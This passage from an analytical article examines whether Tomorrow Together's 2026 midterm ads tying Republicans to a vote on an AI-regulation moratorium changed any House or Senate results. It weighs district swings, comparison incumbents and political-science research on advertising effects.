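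Raw Story's report of his remarks gives no numbers for the spike. The timing is plausible, because Rothschild wrote in mid-September that fears over AI had "burst into the open" after warnings about its potentially disastrous capabilities. But the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed between Pew's February survey (63 percent) and AP-NORC's in late September (64 percent). The comparison is rough, because Pew counted 16 percent as not sure. If Shor was right, people who were already uneasy had become more frightened, which would make AI matter more to them without changing the balance of opinion.

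Voters had also not yet connected these fears to particular politicians. In *Trump and AI*, only 2 percent of likely voters were unsure whether they approved of Trump's performance as president, but 29 percent were unsure about his handling of AI policy. Nearly a third could not say whether he cared more about innovation or safety, even though he had loudly opposed AI regulation for months. This uncertainty supports Shor's view that a party could still define the issue, but also suggests that many voters weren't following it.

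Shor's advice is about catastrophe, and a politician could follow it without mentioning state laws. Tomorrow Together connected catastrophe to state laws in ads that linked the May 2025 vote to "the end of the world". Its tagline appealed to worries about money, which are more common. In a survey by Blue Rose Research (2026), only 51 percent of people said they could usually buy the groceries they needed without worrying much about the cost, and 43 percent felt that the very wealthy play by different rules.

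## Whether the ads changed the results

Rebecca Cooke beat Van Orden in Wisconsin, JoAnna Mendoza beat Ciscomani in Arizona, Paige Cognetti beat Bresnahan in Pennsylvania, and William Lawrence beat Barrett in Michigan. Cooke won by about 22,000 votes out of nearly 330,000, according to The Badger Project's *Cooke flips western Wisconsin House seat on 3rd attempt* (2026). Mendoza led by about 8 points on 5 November, with some votes still to count, according to Singer's *Democrat JoAnna Mendoza wins CD6, unseating incumbent Juan Ciscomani* (2026).

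The table shows the swing in each district, the change in the margin between the parties from one election to the next. If the Republican won by two points in 2024 and the Democrat won by five in 2026, the swing was seven points.

| District | Republican lead in 2024 | Democratic lead in 2026 | Swing to the Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's 3rd (Van Orden) | 2.7 points | About 6.7 points | About 9.4 points |
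| Arizona's 6th (Ciscomani) | 2.5 points | About 8 points | About 10.5 points |
| Pennsylvania's 8th (Bresnahan) | 1.6 points | Democratic win | More than 1.6 points |
| Michigan's 7th (Barrett) | 3.7 points | Democratic win | More than 3.7 points |

To decide the Wisconsin race, the ads would have had to move about 11,000 voters (one in 30) from Van Orden to Cooke or keep about 22,000 of his supporters at home.

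### Four defeats in a landslide

Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points, after losing it by less than three in 2024. They took at least 260 of the 435 seats, the largest majority for either party since 1990. Besides the four targets, 31 Republican representatives lost to Democrats, and almost all of them had also voted for the bill in May 2025. Some of the seats that flipped had once looked solidly Republican, according to CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026). The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Democrats win 4 GOP-held House districts as Pa. incumbents fall* (2026) reported that four Republican incumbents lost in Pennsylvania alone. Tomorrow Together had attacked only one of them.

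The group had also picked representatives who were likely to lose. Raw Story called all four vulnerable three weeks before the election, and CBS News' *Rebecca Cooke defeats GOP Rep. Derrick Van Orden* (2026) described Van Orden's seat as a top Democratic target. Targeting them made sense for a group that wanted to help Democrats win the House, but all four might well have lost without the ads.

Each race had other issues too. Two political scientists at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse explained Cooke's win to The Badger Project without mentioning AI. Anthony Chergosky pointed to the usual midterm losses for the president's party, Trump's approval rating of about 37 percent, and the name recognition Cooke had built in two earlier campaigns. Joseph Heim said that voters in Democratic strongholds such as La Crosse and Eau Claire had turned out enthusiastically, and that voters in the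 closely divided district saw Van Orden as too far to the right.

Turnout could explain a good part of the Wisconsin swing. About 80,000 fewer people voted in the district than in 2024, which is normal for a midterm. If more Republicans than Democrats stayed home, the margin would have moved toward Cooke without anyone changing their mind.

In Pennsylvania, Bresnahan had campaigned in 2024 on banning stock trading by members of Congress, then reported hundreds of trades after taking office. This gave Cognetti, the mayor of Scranton, an easy line of attack. The effect of the AI ads is hard to isolate because their tagline, "Lining their pockets, emptying yours", would have reminded many viewers of the trades. A voter who turned against Bresnahan for enriching himself could have got that idea from either attack.

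In Michigan, Barrett and Lawrence argued about data centers and the war in Iran, according to Green. A voter could have chosen Lawrence because of a data center without seeing an ad about state AI laws. CBS News' *Progressive William Lawrence beats GOP Rep. Tom Barrett in key Michigan district* (2026) called the race one of the most closely watched in the nation, so voters had plenty of other ads to see.

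### Republicans who did not face the ads

A fairer test is to compare the four with similar Republicans whom Tomorrow Together left alone. Seven other House Republicans won by less than four points in 2024, voted for the bill in May 2025, and faced a Democrat in November 2026:

- Mariannette Miller-Meeks and Zach Nunn in Iowa
- Ryan Mackenzie and Scott Perry in Pennsylvania
- Gabe Evans in Colorado
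- Jen Kiggans in Virginia
- Nick Begich in Alaska

Six of the seven lost. Only Begich kept his seat.

If each of the four targets had the same six-in-seven chance of losing without the ads, and the races were independent, the chance that all four would lose was about 54 percent. The real figure was probably higher, because a national wave moves districts together. Four defeats were therefore the most likely result even if the ads had no effect.

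An ad can move a few votes without deciding a seat, so swings are a more sensitive measure than wins and losses. The swing toward the Democrats averaged about 10 points in Wisconsin's 3rd and Arizona's 6th, and nearly 17 in the national House vote. For all four districts to average 17, Cognetti and Lawrence would have had to win the other two by 20 points or more, which is very unlikely because those districts were almost evenly divided two years before. So the districts where the ads ran almost certainly moved toward the Democrats by less than the country did.

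That doesn't mean the ads backfired. Both parties had also campaigned hard in these districts in 2024, and many voters there already had firm opinions. The national total also includes seats that one party barely contested in one of the two years, where the margin can change a great deal. Other Republican incumbents are a better comparison than the national total.

Even without an exact count, knowing who won a race limits how large or small the swing could have been. If an incumbent won by 10 points in 2024 and lost in 2026, the swing against them was more than 10 points. If they won again, it was less. The next table applies this to seven representatives who voted for the bill but were not targets of Tomorrow Together's House ads. Four are from the same states as the targets and three are from elsewhere.

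| Representative | Lead in 2024 | Result in 2026 | Swing to the Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Begich, Alaska | 2.4 points | Won | Under 3 points |
| Jeff Hurd, Colorado's 3rd | 5.0 points | Won | About 5 points at most |
| Eli Crane, Arizona's 2nd | 9.0 points | Won | About 9 points at most |
| Bryan Steil, Wisconsin's 1st | 10.2 points | Lost | Over 10 points |
| Lauren Boebert, Colorado's 4th | 11.6 points | Lost | Over 11 points |
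| Bill Huizenga, Michigan's 4th | 11.7 points | Lost | Over 11 points |
| Brian Fitzpatrick, Pennsylvania's 1st | 12.8 points | Lost | Over 12 points |

Van Orden's swing of about 9.4 points was smaller than Steil's in the same state, while Ciscomani's was larger than Crane's. These comparisons point in opposite directions, and neither is strong evidence about the ads, because the districts differ in many other ways. Crane's, for example, is more rural and more Republican than Ciscomani's. The table also gives only a minimum or a maximum for each representative, so we can't calculate an average from it.

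It does show how much swings varied for reasons unrelated to these ads. In Colorado, one Republican who voted for the bill suffered a swing of at most 5 points and another suffered one of more than 11. With differences that large, four districts are too few to reveal the effect of one ad campaign. If swings typically vary by about four points from one district to the next, the average of four districts can easily be two points too high or too low by chance, which would hide a one-point effect from the ads.

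A bigger problem is that Tomorrow Together didn't choose its districts at random. It may have picked districts where its polling was most promising, and those might have swung further even without the ads. Or it may have picked the ones where Democrats most needed help, which would bias the comparison the other way.

The other districts also had ads about AI. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies used ads about holding technology companies accountable. By some estimates, these ads cost about $60 million. One ad linked Crane to Jeff Bezos and public money for data centers. Even a perfect comparison of swings would therefore measure only what Tomorrow Together added to a message many voters were already hearing. The issue could have helped Democrats everywhere even if this group's ads added little.

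### The Senate races

The Senate races don't show whether Tomorrow Together's ads changed the results either. Sherrod Brown beat Husted in Ohio, although the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Gold reported that Tomorrow Together's total budget for Ohio and Kansas was $2.5 million. Brown was also a former senator whom Ohio voters had known for decades, and Democrats gained nine Senate seats that night.

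Senators Husted and Marshall had both voted to remove the moratorium, so even if the ads hurt them, that would show only that Democrats can damage Republicans over AI in general.

Brown's victory and the industry's losses elsewhere show that a very large advertising budget can fail, but they are weak evidence that Tomorrow Together's ads worked. If $64 million could not win Husted his race, it is hard to see why $1 million in a House district would have defeated Van Orden.

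### What $1 million of advertising can do

The Badger Project reports that the Wisconsin race drew tens of millions of dollars in advertising, with Elon Musk among the donors. If Tomorrow Together split its House money evenly, its $1 million was at most about 5% of the advertising there. Its share may have been larger in a cheaper race, but all four seats were competitive, and these were the most expensive weeks of the campaign.

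Research suggests that ads in House races can change votes. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, published in 2022, the political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied elections from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president down to state treasurer. They compared neighboring counties in different television markets. Such counties often have similar voters, but people in one may see hundreds of ads for a candidate while people in the other see few. The researchers also followed the same places from one election to the next.

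"The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections" (2022) found that television ads affected results at every level, but much more in races for lower offices than in presidential elections. That favors Tomorrow Together, whose ads targeted House members, since most people know far less about their representative than about the president. The paper also found that ads worked mainly by persuading voters rather than by getting a party's own supporters to the polls.

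In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti similarly compared neighboring counties in the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012. Increasing a party's advertising advantage by one standard deviation, a fairly large change for those campaigns, raised its margin by about half a point.

If ads work three times as well in a House race, the same increase would be worth about 1.5 points. But $1 million probably couldn't buy an advantage that large in a district where the parties and their allies were spending tens of millions. Republicans could also respond with more ads of their own.

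Experiments give smaller estimates. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on about 34,000 people, and published the results in 2020 as *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or an unrelated commercial, then asked whom they would vote for. Watching a campaign ad moved support for a candidate by about 0.7 percentage points on average, too little to distinguish from zero. Attack ads were no more effective than positive ones, and the effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

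A gain of 0.7 points for one candidate can widen the margin by up to 1.4, because the other candidate may lose the same amount. That would be a generous estimate for Tomorrow Together, because it assumes that every voter in the district saw an ad, was as attentive as someone taking a survey, and still felt its effect when voting. But the experiments concerned Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and nearly everyone already had an opinion of them. An unfamiliar charge against a little-known representative could be more persuasive.

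The most discouraging evidence comes from Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 paper, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, which combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which voters a real campaign contacts and then measure the difference. The paper's best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns could persuade people months before the vote, but that effect faded, and contact close to election day usually had no detectable effect.

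Most of those experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits, so the evidence on television and online ads is thinner. Kalla and Broockman also found an exception that fits Tomorrow Together's argument. Persuasion could work when a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to find the voters who would mind. For example, in Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group identified voters who supported abortion rights and told them the Republican incumbent did not.

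The moratorium meets the first condition if Ganapathy was right that four in five voters opposed the Republican position. The second condition is more doubtful. Polling all four districts to choose a message, as the group did, takes much less work than asking individual voters for their views and then contacting those most likely to switch. A television ad also reaches many people who have already decided.

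The timing of the ads may have helped. In the 2006 Texas governor's race, Alan Gerber, James Gimpel and colleagues persuaded Rick Perry's campaign to let them randomize when and where about $2 million of television and radio ads ran. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, published in 2011, reports that the television ads had a strong effect on voters' preferences that largely disappeared within a week or so. This suggests that a group with only $1 million per district should spend it late. But Perry's ads ran months before the election, when voters were hearing little else about the race, while Tomorrow Together's ads competed with everyone else's.

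Together these studies suggest that the ads changed the margin in each district by between zero and about 1.5 points, most likely toward the lower end. In Wisconsin, 1.5 points would have been about 5,000 votes, less than a quarter of Cooke's lead. Mendoza's lead was larger still, so the ads almost certainly did not decide either race. In Pennsylvania and Michigan, they could plausibly have decided the result only if the Democrat's final lead was below about 1.5 points.

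The spending was reasonable when the group chose its targets, because nobody knew then that Democrats would win the national vote by 14 points. In a normal year, one of these districts could easily have been decided by a few thousand votes, and half a point would have been worth paying for.

### The test the group could have run

Tomorrow Together does not appear to have published any test of whether the ads changed votes, even though Flaherty had called the campaign an experiment as much as an ad buy and measuring the effect would have been possible.

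The simplest method would have been a survey experiment like Coppock's. The group could have shown the ads to randomly chosen voters in the four districts and an unrelated video to others, then compared their answers. Campaigns do this often, and it can show which of several ads works best. The group may have done it privately, although the only research Axios described was polling.

The group could have tested the ads better by randomizing where they ran. If some of the ads ran online, it could have split each district into small areas, drawn lots to decide which areas got the ads, and later surveyed voters in the areas with and without them. It could also have compared the election results by precinct. These comparisons would have given the group some evidence about real viewers, who may skip an ad or look away.

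Either test would have needed to be large. A simple survey experiment needs about 39,000 people in each of its two groups to have a good chance of detecting an effect of one percentage point on vote choice. With 1,600 people in total, it could reliably detect only effects of about seven points or more, far larger than any political ad is likely to have. Researchers need fewer people if they interview them both before and after the ads or use their voting history, but a good test would still have cost a noticeable part of a $4 million budget.

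Leaving some areas without ads would have meant persuading fewer potential voters in a race that looked close, so the group had a reason not to do it. But if the purpose was to convince other Democrats, a careful test in one district would have been more useful than four victories in a year when nearly every vulnerable Republican lost.

### AI as an issue after the election

Campaigners and journalists who thought the issue of AI had helped Democrats mostly credited causes other than Tomorrow Together. The summary of *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) credits voters' anger over data centers with contributing to Democratic victories. Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, but the measures didn't cover chatbots or who should write AI laws.

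Just before the election, Tech Oversight had argued that the number of ads mentioning Big Tech was evidence that the message worked. By its count, Democrats and their allies ran only two such ads from 2020 to 2024, then used the theme in more than 130 races in 2026. Campaigns test messages before spending large sums on them, and Tech Oversight reasoned that so many would not have settled on the same message otherwise.

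This argument has some merit, because professional campaigns have more data than outsiders and lose if they choose badly. But campaigns copy each other and often share pollsters and consultants. Tech Oversight found that the most common ads tied technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, so voters might have responded to the part about their electricity bills. The group also campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies and urged Democrats to keep using the message, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

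In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Luke Hewitt, David Broockman and colleagues analyzed 146 experiments that US campaigns had run on 617 ads in 2018 and 2020. Some ads persuaded people more than others, but common theories about what makes an ad persuasive were little help in predicting which ones, so taking a popular position on AI doesn't guarantee that an ad will be effective.

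Results were mixed in the races Tech Oversight picked as examples. Laurie Buckhout, whom one ad attacked over support from an AI super PAC, lost in North Carolina. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom another attacked over tax breaks for Meta, won by more than six points. Crane also won. These were three of 136 races, and all three Republicans might have had the same results without the ads.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million backing the losing side in those races and $28.3 million backing the winning side.

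The biggest of those losses are weak evidence that voters rejected the industry, because the candidates were Republicans, and most Republicans in close races lost no matter who paid for their ads. In a Florida House race, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 supporting the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz. Public First's Republican arm, which wants stronger AI safeguards, spent about $857,000 supporting his opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by about five points, according to Sataua. If the election had been a judgment on the two networks, this race would count as a win for the industry.

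The national wave against Republicans also helped most of the attacks over AI. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Almost any group that attacked vulnerable Republicans in 2026 could claim a good record.

White makes a similar point about the win rate of Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, which boasted that it had backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Unlike Fairshake, Tomorrow Together did not pad its record with safe seats, but its four wins in four House races are just as misleading as a measure of influence, because they also depend heavily on which races the group chose.

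A Los Angeles race that Tomorrow Together stayed out of may be the most useful for separating the effect of AI from the effect of party. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic incumbent whom Leading the Future had supported and Guardrails Alliance had attacked, lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzales-Torres. The national swing against Republicans can't explain that result. But Gonzales-Torres also ran to his left in a year when several Democratic incumbents lost to other Democrats, so AI was only one possible reason for his defeat.
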